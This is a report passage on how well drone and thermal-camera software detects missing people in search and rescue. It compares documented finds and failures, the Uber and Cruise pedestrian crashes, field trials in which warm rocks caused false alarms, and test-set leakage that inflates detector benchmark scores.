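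SARUAV had a second success in August 2024, when a mountain rescue team in South Tyrol used it to find the body of a missing person. Two helicopters had already searched the area, according to the University of Wrocław's *Another missing person found using the SARUAV system*. The university, which has ties to the company, does not report what the drone photographs showed or how many hits the rescuers had to check.

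### A hillwalker in Glencoe and a helmet on Monviso

Two other finds came from programs that look for unusual colours. Dan Roach and David Binks, mountain rescue volunteers in the English Lake District, wrote one called SARDO in their spare time. It plans the drone's flight, photographs the ground, marks clusters of unusual colour and works out a grid reference for each. In October 2023 they took it to Glencoe in Scotland, where the hillwalker Charlie Kelly had been missing for more than six weeks. They found his body within an hour of starting to fly, according to the drone news site DroneXL, which cites an article in Wired.

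Kelly lay in a gully that searchers had already covered. A local team leader said that on such ground you could walk within five or ten metres of somebody without seeing them. Binks said the colours were hard for the human eye to pick out but stood out strongly in the computer's analysis. The account does not specify the colours or the number of other clusters Binks and Roach had to examine before they found him.

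In a well-documented Italian case, software helped rescuers find the body of Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old surgeon who disappeared in September 2024 on Monviso, a mountain near the French border. On 29 July 2025, Italy's alpine rescue corps took 2,600 drone photographs of the mountain's north face in five hours. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, software searched them in an afternoon and flagged a cluster of red pixels. The pixels were Ivaldo's helmet, still on his head as he lay face down in a steep gully. The rescuers confirmed the find by 31 July and recovered the body by helicopter.

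The software did not recognise Ivaldo as a person. Advnture's *The future of mountain rescue?* describes a few distinct red pixels, which rescuers only later found were his helmet. For this search too, the published accounts do not give the number of false candidates. The rescue corps had spent a year and a half improving how the program recognised colours and shapes, presumably with some attention to false alarms, but none of the reports includes test results.

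### Searches in 2026

On 23 June 2026 two hikers in their early twenties did not return from a walk in Australia's Snowy Mountains. The state fire service sent up a drone as darkness fell (Fire and Rescue NSW, 2026). Its software marked the pair in the bush, and the operator zoomed in with a thermal camera to confirm the find. The hikers were also waving the red light of a mobile phone at the drone, so the operator might have spotted them without the software. The case shows that the system can work on a real search, but not that it was necessary in this one.

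Inspector Phillip Eberle, who oversaw the search, said the software may report that an object has a "35 per cent chance of being human", and the pilot then flies over to look. He said the program would miss people if the team demanded certainty. DroneXL (2026) approves of the low threshold because a pilot can deal with false alarms, whereas a missed hiker may die. But people are so rare in the bush that a score of 35% does not mean 35 out of every 100 such objects are people, and the pilot has to fly to each one. The fire service has not published how many objects it checked that night.

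A much larger search in Russia had not found the Usoltsev family by late October. They had disappeared in the forest near Krasnoyarsk more than a year earlier, according to РИА Новости's *Нейросеть завершила анализ снимков на месте поисков Усольцевых* (2026). Drones had spent more than 100 hours in the air and taken over 90,000 photographs. The volunteer search organisation LizaAlert told the press that a neural network had analysed the photographs, followed by a group of human reviewers. Иванчин (2026), in *Свыше 90 тысяч снимков с воздуха в поисках Усольцевых проанализировал ИИ*, adds that the volunteers were pleased with the drones, which they had used on six trips. Nobody can yet tell whether the network missed the family or the drones never photographed them.

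### What separates the finds from the failures

In every successful search, the missing person was visible in the images, while in the unsuccessful ones the person either wasn't visible or may not have been. This is the clearest difference between these searches, and it has little to do with software.

| Search | Images | What people had to check | Was the person in the images? |
|---|---|---|---|
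| Japan, 2023 | 18,759 | 5,234 frames from the anomaly detector; 1,522 and 1,377 from the trained one | Unknown |
| Germany, 2025 | 10,659 | All the images; then 238 places on the ground | Almost certainly not |
| Russia, 2026 | Over 90,000 | Not published | Unknown |
| Poland, 2021 | 782 | 81 hits | Yes, in three |
| Scotland, 2023 | Not published | Not published | Yes |
| Italy, 2025 | 2,600 | Not published | Yes |
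| Australia, 2026 | Live video | Not published | Yes |

The false-alarm rate in Poland was not obviously lower than in Japan. SARUAV produced about 10 hits per 100 photographs, while the better of the two detectors in Japan flagged about 7 frames per 100. The units differ, since a flagged frame can contain several boxes and a hit can draw on several photographs, but the Polish program evidently produced false alarms too. The rescuers succeeded because they had only 81 hits to check, could dismiss a false one in seconds, and had photographed the right field.

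The type of software doesn't explain which searches succeeded either. The trained detector worked in Poland and failed in Japan. Colour-based methods found nothing useful in the forests of Japan and gave little help in Germany, but they led rescuers to the bodies in Glencoe and on Monviso. Terrain is probably a better explanation. Both bodies lay in gullies on rocky mountains, where few trees hide a helmet or a jacket and the background is mostly dull in colour. Rocks that a trained detector may mistake for people because of their shape are therefore a good background for a program that looks only for unusual colours. Two cases are too few to establish this, but it follows from how the methods work.

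How the drones flew also mattered. Murphy and Manzini based their recommendations on the Japanese search, and the Polish flights had largely met them two years earlier. They advise taking still photographs instead of video, with the camera pointing straight down, on an automatic flight path that covers the whole area. Neighbouring photographs should overlap by about 60% so that each spot appears in at least two. The drone should fly at a height that makes a person look about as large as in the training images, preferably near midday, when shadows are short. In mountains, keeping to that height means dividing the slope into roughly level steps and flying each one separately. These recommendations are sensible, but neither researcher has tested them by flying the same area with and without them.

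Flying the drone well helps little if the person is buried. Murphy and Manzini mention that an anomaly detector found none of the victims in a search after the 2015 floods on the Blanco River in Texas. The searchers expected the bodies to be a mile or more downstream, coated in mud and tangled in debris. The Conversation's *Why drones and AI can’t quickly find missing flood victims, yet* (2025), an article by robotics researchers with experience of such searches, points out that no set of training images shows people in that state. It suggests that software look instead for heaps of debris large enough to hide a body, and for straight lines and artificial colours, so that searchers know where to go first.

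A low detection threshold can be a mistake when false detections are hard to check. In Australia, a pilot could check a doubtful object by flying closer. After a flood, a team may have to climb through mud and wreckage to reach each candidate, and too many false ones would exhaust the team. At Weitefeld, police took two days to check 238 places. A rescue team therefore can't just copy a threshold that worked for another team.

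People made the final identification in all of the finds. An analyst in Poland recognised the man on a screen, the Australian operator used a thermal camera, and the Italian rescuers had to establish what the red pixels were. Such checks catch rocks that the software has marked as people, but they catch people it has missed only if somebody also looks at the images in which it marked nothing.

### Searches that nobody announces

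The finds are a biased sample, because a rescue service has more reason to publicize finding a missing person with new software than a day spent checking boulders. The university's announcement calls the South Tyrol case only the second automatic detection with SARUAV, three years after the first, although rescue services in several countries had the program. It doesn't say how many searches they used it in. Without that number, and without knowing how often the missing person was in the photographs, we can't tell how reliably the software detects people.

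The documented failures are not typical either. The researchers joined the Japanese and German searches only after about three weeks, when ordinary methods had failed and the missing person was probably dead. Easy cases would already have been solved by then. The failed and successful searches therefore differed in difficulty, so comparing them cannot give a success rate for the software.

Murphy and Manzini knew of only three real searches in which anyone had used such methods, with one success. That count depends on what teams choose to publish. Ведомости's *«Лиза Алерт»: ИИ впервые помог найти пропавшего человека в 2019 году* (2026) reports that LizaAlert says AI first helped it find a missing person in 2019, two years before the Polish rescue. РАПСИ's *Глава "ЛизаАлерт" рассказал, как нейросети ускорили поиск пропавших людей* (2026) reports the organisation's claim that in 2024 its system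 for the first time found more missing people in aerial photographs than its human reviewers did. If that is right, it is more informative than any single rescue, because it compares software with people on the same task. Judging the claim would require knowing how many people the software and the reviewers each found, and how many false alarms the reviewers had to sort through.

Search teams could keep better records without new technology. For every search, a team could note the number of images, the software's threshold, the number of candidates and the time spent checking them. When someone later finds the missing person by other means, the team could check whether its photographs show that person. A visible person whom the software did not mark is a proven miss, and such cases are the only direct way to learn how often the software overlooks missing people.

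The question is pressing for SARDO because, since Glencoe, rescuers have used it mostly to rule out areas so that ground teams can search elsewhere. For that purpose, false alarms are a nuisance, but a single miss sends searchers away from the right place. Searchers had already wrongly ruled out Charlie Kelly's gully. Unless recall has been measured for the terrain being searched, a drone survey that finds nothing justifies lowering an area's priority, but not ruling it out.

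## Accidents in which machines took people for objects

Search teams rarely learn who their software missed, but after a serious road accident, investigators can often recover the vehicle's data and work out how its software handled the person it hit. The most detailed such record comes from a self-driving test car in Arizona.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline here follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*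 (2019).

The car's radar detected the woman in good time, 5.6 seconds before impact and from more than 100 m away. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a goal that depended on the label and from the tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had already located the object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane.

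Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to calculate speed and direction, so it usually treated a newly labelled object as stationary. It always did so with "other" objects, to which it assigned no goal.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
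| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane, directly in its way |

The woman was walking across the lanes the whole time. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m per second, a person crosses a 3.6 m wide lane in about two and a half seconds. But until the last 1.5 seconds, the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel up the next lane, and neither path would have brought her in front of the car.

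The lost history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some history, but the prediction was still wrong because it was based on vehicles and bicycles following their lane. A steady but wrong label could therefore have been as dangerous as a changing one.

The NTSB says the software never labelled her a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But it also says the software could predict such a crossing for anyone it kept labelling as a pedestrian, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The bicycle may have contributed to the wrong labels, but the investigators report no test of this.

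### A second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian, whom it had classified as an unknown object. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the only option was to brake hard. Uber had limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. Under these restrictions it needed about 40 m to stop from 43 mph, and it had little more than 20 m. At 2.6 seconds it would have needed about 42 m and had just under 50 m. A correct prediction at that point could have prevented the collision even with Uber's limits, if the brakes responded without delay.

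With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software still did not brake. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it had programmed the software to wait one second in every emergency, including real ones, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to use maximum braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

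The operator was supposed to make up for the software's mistakes, but she had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down, so the software's mistakes alone do not account for her death.

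Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. In a test described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. But Uber had made several changes at once, and the new software got her label right, so the test doesn't show how much keeping the history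 would have helped on its own. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

### A pedestrian under a robotaxi

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 looks similar but involved a different failure. A car with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

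The taxi's software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian while she crossed the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the software lost track of her about a second after the Nissan hit her, then recognised her only intermittently. The taxi braked because something was in the road ahead, regardless of what it was. This rule is safer than treating an unknown object as stationary, but the software issued the brake command only a quarter of a second before impact.

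The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for an investigation report that Cruise (2024) released. It concluded that the changing label did not cause the dragging, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. The software had instead misjudged where the woman was and registered a collision with the side of the taxi, for which it was programmed to pull over. Because of a map error, it did not register that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not label or track them.

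Koopman objects to calling the first impact unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have missed the woman if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent replies in effect that a reasonable human driver could not have reacted that fast. Both are right, but Koopman's standard is fairer for a product whose makers advertise superhuman reactions.

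### The robot and the box of peppers

The evidence that a robot in South Korea mistook a man for a box is much weaker. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robotic arm that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets pressed a man against a conveyor belt at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong. He died of head and chest injuries. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly.

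The next day, news reports citing the police attributed the death to an apparent malfunction in which the robot "identified the man as a box", as The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) put it. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that the police believed this explanation at that stage.

A day later the police gave a different account. Kim, a reporter for the Associated Press, quoted the head of investigations at the local station, who said the robot had no advanced artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes. A second officer, who was not authorised to speak to the press, said security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably set off the robot. The officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Early evidence suggested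 human error, but the police were still checking the machine for defects.

According to the second account, the sensor correctly detected a box, but the machine could not recognise that a man was holding it. A separate sensor that stopped the arm whenever a person came within reach might have saved him, but a better box detector would not have.

Neither the police nor any other authority appears to have published a final finding. The man's death, its location and the task he was doing are well established. The claim that the robot mistook him for a box of produce comes from early reporting, and a police officer later denied it. *インシデント 599*, the Japanese page for the AI Incident Database's entry on the case, still describes a robot that reportedly could not tell a man from boxes of produce.

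### How far the lessons apply to drones

Uber's car had radar and lidar as well as cameras, and it tracked each object over time. Most search software examines still photographs one by one, without a tracking history, so it cannot fail in the way Uber's did. Software that follows people through drone video could fail that way if a change of label breaks a person's track. Unfamiliar surroundings are also a less likely explanation in Tempe than at the Giant's Causeway, because Uber had mapped the route and its cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

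The "other" label is more relevant because it resembles the "unknown" label that researchers are trying to add to detectors. Uber's software labelled the woman "other" several times, but it treated objects with that label as stationary. A search program with an "unknown" label would be no safer if its operators hid finds labelled "unknown" to shorten the list.

These accidents don't help estimate how often drones miss people. They are known because someone was badly hurt, and they happened under different conditions. A car has seconds to respond to a person nearby, while a search team may have hours to examine an image in which a body is a few pixels wide.

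### Why there is no drone case on record

There appears to be no published case in which investigators established that drone software missed a lost person because the person looked like a rock or another object. The closest evidence is the detector's failure to mark searchers in the images from Japan, but those searchers were not missing, and nobody established why the detector failed.

The death of Paul Miller, a Canadian hiker, shows how such a case might come about. He disappeared in Joshua Tree National Park, California, in July 2018, and more than 100 volunteers looked for him. His remains appeared in drone photographs taken in the summer of 2019, but nobody reported them until that December, according to the Associated Press' *Human remains found in California park ID'd as Canadian man*. The park's superintendent told the television station KESQ that the remains lay in a canyon, hidden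 behind a rock. CTV News' *Guelph man's remains found in California* reports that the first searchers had come within 15 feet of the spot. A person found him in the photographs, and the reports do not mention software having missed him. If no one had looked closely, the archived photographs would have seemed to show that he was somewhere else.

To prove that a drone missed someone, a search team must know where the person was when it passed. Survivors can sometimes tell them. A woman lost in a forest on Maui for more than two weeks described helicopters flying over without seeing her, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hawaii woman expresses gratitude after wilderness rescue*. Without her account, the crews would have had no reason to think they had missed anyone. People who die cannot give such accounts, and their bodies may have moved before anyone finds them.

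Poor records make it harder still. At a March 2026 inquest into the death of Grant Lowry, whom English police and mountain rescuers had searched for, the jury heard that searchers had not properly checked a heat source because an officer thought the bushes were too thick. *Jury finds unsatisfactory uncoordinated search led to delayed discovery* (2026), by Leigh Day, the law firm that represented the family, also describes a failure to record information. It does not say that the heat source was Lowry or that the camera was on a drone. But the case shows that searchers can also fail to check an alarm properly, and that this may emerge only in court.

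Even proof that the software missed a person would not show that it had mistaken the person for a rock. Uber's investigators could read the label the software assigned at each moment, but a search team would have only an unmarked photograph. To learn more, the team would have to rerun the same version of the software with a lower threshold. A low-confidence box around the body would suggest that the original threshold was too high, while no box would suggest a more basic failure. Neither result would show whether the person's shape, clothing or small size caused the miss.

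Search planners therefore work with a probability of detection, the chance that a search will find someone who is in the area. The Norwegian Police drone unit, which designed its search techniques to raise this figure, points out that a find requires both a clear line of sight and enough pixels of colour or heat. If p is the chance that the person is in an area before the flight, and d the probability of detection, the chance that he or she is there after a search finds nothing is

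p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 40%. On open ground where d is 90%, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance to about 6%. In a wood where branches hide half the ground, the same software has a d of 45%, and the chance is still 27% after an unsuccessful search. Searchers who used the open-ground figure in the wood would abandon it far too soon. Researchers cannot determine d from ordinary searches, so they have to measure it by flying over people whose positions they already know.

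## A thermal field trial in which warm rocks outnumbered people

Burke and colleagues ran a field trial with a thermal camera on a drone in March 2017, in the woodland of western Tanzania. Students stood or sat in the bush, posing as poachers, while the drone flew over at 70 m and then 100 m. The researchers had recorded everyone's position by GPS, so they could count both the people the software missed and its false alarms. On an evening flight over hot rocks, the software found 7 of 25 people among 289 detections at the lower height and 431 at the higher. On a morning flight at the same site, it found all 11 people among 15 and 11 detections, respectively. This is the clearest measured case of software mistaking warm rocks for people, although the numbers need careful interpretation.

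### How the software chose its candidates

The method came from astronomy. *Adapting astronomical source detection software to help detect animals in thermal images* (Longmore, Collins and colleagues, 2017) describes using star-finding software to pick out cows and people on an English farm. The team deliberately chose a fairly uniform field, where a warm body stands out much as a star does against a dark sky, but the Tanzanian woodland had many other warm objects.

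The Tanzanian software looked for body-sized patches that were among the hottest 1% of pixels and contrasted with their surroundings. It ignored the outer 50 pixels of each frame, where the lens made the ground look colder than it was. It measured contrast by how much the temperature varied in a square around each pixel, about as wide as a person would look from the drone's height. This test rules out the middle of a warm clearing but keeps a person on cool grass.

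Finally, the software followed each patch through the video with a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position in the next frame from its past movement. If a patch appeared near the predicted position, the software treated it as the same object. A patch that matched no prediction started a new track, and the number of detections is the number of tracks started. The researchers then checked every candidate by eye.

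On average, the 1% rule passes about 2,200 pixels of each trimmed 540 by 412 frame, however warm or cold the scene is. A person 50 cm across fills about 30 pixels at 70 m, so the hottest 1% has room for more than 70 people. When only a few are in view, most of it must be something else. On cool, even ground the surplus is slightly warmer soil, which the contrast and size tests can remove. Hot rocks of the right size pass those tests and can cause false alarms. If they are hotter than the people, they can also fill the 1% and leave the people out. Burke and colleagues list this as one reason people were missed, and say that others were missed because they were so close to a hot rock that the two merged.

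### Seven flights

The percentages in this table are the share of detections that were people.

| Flight | People present | Found at 70 m | Found at 100 m | Main causes of error, apart from vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: site 1, 4:06 p.m. | 23 | 3 of 187 detections (1.6%) | 3 of 117 (2.6%) | Warm ground, branches |
| 2: site 1, 6:46 p.m. | 15 | 9 of 44 (20%) | 8 of 57 (14%) | Haze, branches |
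| 3: site 1, 7:02 p.m. | 15 | 10 of 11 (91%) | 11 of 19 (58%) | Hot rocks |
| 4: site 1, 7:32 a.m. | 22 | 17 of 31 (55%) | 18 of 26 (69%) | None |
| 5: site 2, 7:12 p.m. | 25 | 7 of 289 (2.4%) | 7 of 431 (1.6%) | Hot rocks |
| 6: site 2, 7:23 a.m. | 11 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 11 of 11 (100%) | None |
| 7: site 2, 7:12 p.m. | 7 | 3 of 225 (1.3%) | 4 of 345 (1.2%) | Branches, hot rocks |

Flights 5, 6 and 7 are the most informative because they took place at one site within about 24 hours. The software produced hundreds of false alarms on the first evening, almost none the next morning and hundreds again that evening. The rocks' shapes and sizes stayed the same, so the difference must come from something that changes over a day, probably stored heat.

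Flight 3 took place at almost the same hour as the two bad evening flights, and Burke and colleagues name hot rocks as its main source of error, yet only one of its 11 detections at 70 m was not a person. Site 1 may have had less bare rock, or the day may have been cloudier. The researchers kept no detailed record of the weather and do not say how rocky each site was, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

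The percentages probably understate the software's precision, because Burke and colleagues counted each detected person once but did not remove repeats from the total number of detections. The camera's jerky movement broke tracks, so one person or rock could produce several. Still, each of the seven people on flight 5 would have had to produce about 20 tracks to account for even half of its 289 detections, whereas 11 people produced just 11 tracks on flight 6 at 100 m. Most of the detections on flight 5 were therefore almost certainly false. The 282 detections left after counting each person once do not represent 282 separate rocks, because the software may have counted the same rock many times, and the researchers did not publish separate totals for rocks, branches and patches of warm ground.

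The trial is weaker evidence that evening heat hides people than that it causes false alarms. Flight 5 had 25 people and flight 6 only 11. Vegetation hid people on every flight, so if the extra students on flight 5 were under trees, the software would have missed more people at any hour. In a companion paper, *Detecting 'poachers' with drones* (Hambrecht, Brown and colleagues, 2019), three people looked for the students in stills from the same flights. They found fewer under dense canopy and fewer far from the drone's flight line, but the time of day made no significant difference. One remedy for vegetation is to combine thermal images taken along a flight path. *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* reports 92.3% precision with this method on two people walking through forest.

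The two papers also give different numbers of participants. Hambrecht and colleagues report 10 to 20 per flight, each at one of 24 positions, while Burke and colleagues list between 7 and 25. Burke and colleagues illustrate errors caused by rocks with a frame labelled as flight 6 at 100 m, but their table shows no false alarms for that flight. The label may have been meant to say flight 7. They chose the 1% cut-off after examining the same footage, which favours the software. None of these problems could make 431 detections a good result, but seven flights are too few to estimate how often such a result would occur elsewhere.

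### Why rock looks like a person in the evening

Every surface gives off radiation according to its temperature:

L = AσT⁴

Here L is the power given off, A the area of the surface, σ a constant and T the temperature in kelvin. If the surfaces are otherwise alike, skin at 30 °C (303 K) gives off about 14% more than the same area of ground at 20 °C, but only 3% more than rock at 28 °C. A thermal camera can typically measure differences of about 0.05 °C between pixels, so it would still record the 2 °C difference between skin and rock. But ordinary ground also varies by a degree or two, which makes it difficult to tell whether such a difference comes from a person.

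Sunlight affects the ground's temperature more than the air does, and the ground keeps some of the sun's heat after sunset. How long it stays warm depends on the surface. *WiSARD* (Broyles, Hayner and Leung, 2022), which describes a large set of search images, notes that rock and sand hold more heat than grass or soil. In the mid-afternoon, the whole scene may be about as warm as a person, which fits the poor result of flight 1. After sunset, the grass cools first, leaving the rocks as warm patches on a cooler background. Some of these patches are the size of a person seen from above, so they match what the Tanzanian software was meant to detect. Most of the rocks have lost their heat by dawn.

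As a rock warms or cools, at some point it has the same apparent temperature as a person beside it, and the two become indistinguishable in the image. Engineers call this thermal crossover. It is most common around dawn and dusk but can happen at any time. When the rock is hotter than the person, the person appears as a dark patch on a bright surface, and software that keeps the hottest pixels will miss them even if the patch is clear.

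Warming ground can quickly make people hard to see in thermal footage. Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018), in *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras*, filmed people on the same ground in South Africa twice in one morning. At 8:00 five people were clearly visible. By 9:30 the ground had warmed so much that the researchers needed arrows to point out three. The drone was only 15 m up, so the people's size in the image was not the problem. Animal burrows that had stayed warm overnight also produced false sources in the early morning, though their shapes made them recognisable.

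A fixed temperature threshold would not solve this. *Requirements and Limitations of Thermal Drones for Effective Search and Rescue* (Burke, McWhirter and colleagues, 2019) describes a test at Morecambe Bay in England that measured the temperatures of volunteers in several hiding places within a few hours. Their average readings ranged from 9.9 °C in the middle of a wood to 22.5 °C on a sea wall. The stones of the sea wall read up to 14.4 °C, so a threshold low enough to detect the person in the wood would also have flagged the wall. Some of the spread is probably camera error, since the surroundings of a volunteer in a pond read 1.3 °C on a day when the air was at 13 to 15 °C. Ordinary thermal cameras can be wrong by 5 °C in absolute temperature, although they measure differences between neighbouring pixels well.

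Some designs nevertheless assume a fixed temperature. *A bio-inspired swarm UAV framework integrating thermal sensing and optimization-based coordination* proposes that search drones treat readings of 36 to 38 °C as the most likely to be a person. That is the temperature inside a healthy body, not on the surface of skin or clothing. The Morecambe volunteers were all far below that range, and a rock in strong sun could reach it.

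The Morecambe test also shows that cool rocks are no obstacle to detecting people. One volunteer lying among the rocks of the sea wall was invisible from the ground and very hard to see in a colour image, but was about 8 °C warmer than the rocks. The same hottest-1% method found this person at midday. It missed people only in the wood. Its false alarms were engines, roofs and warmed or reflective rocks. The researchers easily dismissed these by eye but did not count them.

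Weak contrast becomes weaker when a person appears small in the image, because a pixel that covers part of the person and part of the ground records an average of the two, weighted by area. If a person at 30 °C fills 30% of a pixel and ground at 20 °C fills the rest, the pixel records 23 °C. Burke and colleagues calculate that an object must be about 10 pixels across for its average reading to be accurate. With the camera used in Tanzania, the drone would have had to fly at about 40 m for a body 50 cm wide to span 10 pixels.

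### Detectors that learn from thermal images

Unlike the Tanzanian software, a trained detector can, at least in principle, learn to tell a rock from a person. *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones* (Doull, Chalmers and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 trial, in roughly the same place, of Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector described earlier. The researchers had trained it on about 6,000 aerial images of people, cars and African animals. They ran it on 1,400 images of five volunteers. About 980 of these were thermal images taken at dawn or dusk, and the rest were colour images taken at midday. They then sorted the images by how much of the ground was rock.

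| Ground covered by rock | Detections | False positives | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 1,578 | 178 | 11% |
| 40% to 70% | 1,498 | 429 | 29% |
| Over 70% | 1,152 | 659 | 57% |

The false positives in this table add up to 1,266, but Doull and colleagues give 1,089 elsewhere. Even if all 177 extra false positives belonged to the rockiest images, the share there would still be 49%, so the trend would remain. Its cause is less certain, because the researchers do not give the number of images in each group or the mix of thermal and colour images, and the share would also rise if the detector found fewer people on rocky ground. Heat probably matters, because the thermal images produced 1,059 false positives, about one per image, and the colour images only 33. But the detector also responded far less to colour images, finding only 14% of the people in them.

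People who searched the same images made 226 false reports. The detector was therefore worse at dismissing rocks than inexperienced volunteers were. Doull and colleagues concluded that it needed more training, which is plausible given how few images it had learned from, but they did not test this explanation.

Broyles and colleagues had more data, a set of 22,156 thermal images from Washington State, nearly a third of which showed rocky terrain. They trained YOLOv5 on part of the set, and it reached a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 95.9%. But the images were video frames a fifth of a second apart, and the researchers do not say that they kept whole flights out of training, so the test may have included near-copies of training images. They also show the detector failing on a rocky shore, where it reported people who were not there and missed the people present. At another site, at dusk,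 it mistook a person-sized branch for a person.

Newer detectors do well on average. *Evaluation of Deep Learning Methods for Human Detection in Drone Thermal Images* (Khazai, Asghari Beirami and Rahbari, 2025) reports an average precision of 89% for YOLOv8. Average precision combines precision and recall over all thresholds. But Venkat and Anjali report that a small current detector found only 54.5% of people, at 0.14 false alarms per frame, on recordings kept out of training.

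The most relevant recent test is in *Human Detection in UAV Thermal Imagery* (Ulmămei, D'Adamo and colleagues, 2025), because it includes mountains filmed on clear days, when sunlit rock should be warm. The researchers combined these images with others into a set of more than 75,000 and trained several detectors on it. The YOLO models scored about 85% overall, but only about 28% on the people who appeared smallest. A tenth of the people in the set filled 40 pixels or fewer, and a Tanzanian student seen from 70 m, at about 30 pixels, would have been among them. So current detectors are weakest at the sizes in the 2017 trial, though these scores combine all kinds of error and do not show how many false alarms came from warm rock.

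More training images should help a detector distinguish a boulder's outline from a body's, provided there are enough pixels to show the outline, but they cannot add contrast that the camera did not record. In the shore scene where Broyles and colleagues' thermal detector failed, the people were about as warm as the rocks around them. A second detector, working from a colour image of the same scene, found a person there with high confidence.

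## Benchmark tests on new places and in bad conditions

Detectors that score above 80% in published tests can still do badly in the field. The detector Manzini and Murphy used in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad matched the best published results on the HERIDAL benchmark, yet it marked rocks as people and missed members of the search team. Several research teams have since measured how well detectors work in new places, in poor light and in simulated bad weather.

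### Why published scores can be too high

A fair test uses images unlike those the detector trained on. This is hard to arrange with drone footage, because frames taken seconds apart are nearly identical. If researchers shuffle all their frames and set a fifth aside for testing, most test frames will have a near-copy in the training set. The detector can then score well by memorizing a particular hillside, so the score is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, a 2024 study of driving images, describes the effect of deliberately leaking training scenes into a clean test set in steps. Scores rose by more than 12% in each of the first two steps and by no more than 5% in later ones, so even a modest overlap can inflate a score considerably.

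Researchers can also leave out the empty ground where false alarms would occur. Broyles and colleagues cut their colour images into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and kept only 0.1% of the tiles without a person. Their colour detector then reached a precision of 94.4% and a recall of 84.5%. But a frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels makes about 40 such tiles, and a lone hiker appears in only one or two. If the detector raised a false alarm in one of every 100 empty tiles, restoring 39 empty tiles for each person would lower its precision from 94% to about 66%.

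A headline score such as average precision does not depend on a threshold, but a search team has to choose one before it knows how the detector will behave on the terrain.

### Copied images and new locations

Venkat and Anjali checked a publicly shared release of HERIDAL and found that 66 of its 103 test images were exact copies of training images. Two location codes that appeared only in the test set were also aliases for places in the training set, so a researcher who split the images by code would still have had the same places in both sets. Venkat and Anjali make no claim about other releases.

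Venkat and Anjali removed the copies and merged the aliases, leaving 1,582 images of 3,091 people at 15 locations. They then trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, three times, holding out a different group of locations for testing each time. The copies changed their results by less than one percentage point, because keeping whole locations apart had already dealt with most of the problem. The effect could be much larger for anyone training and testing on the release as published, but they do not report that comparison for HERIDAL.

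They do report a similar test on HIT-UAV, a public set of thermal drone images. They inferred from the frame numbers that the images came from 39 recording sessions, each with frames in both the published training and test sets. Their own very small detector found 32.7% of the people in the published test images. When they split the images so that no session had frames in both sets, it found 12.3%, and false alarms rose from 0.11 to 0.18 per frame.

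This drop does not measure leakage alone. The grouping of images into sessions is a guess that nobody has checked against flight logs, and the two tests differed in other ways. Venkat and Anjali had also tuned part of the detector on some frames later used as test images, and they call the comparison exploratory. The comparison still shows that dividing the same images differently can change recall by a factor of more than two.

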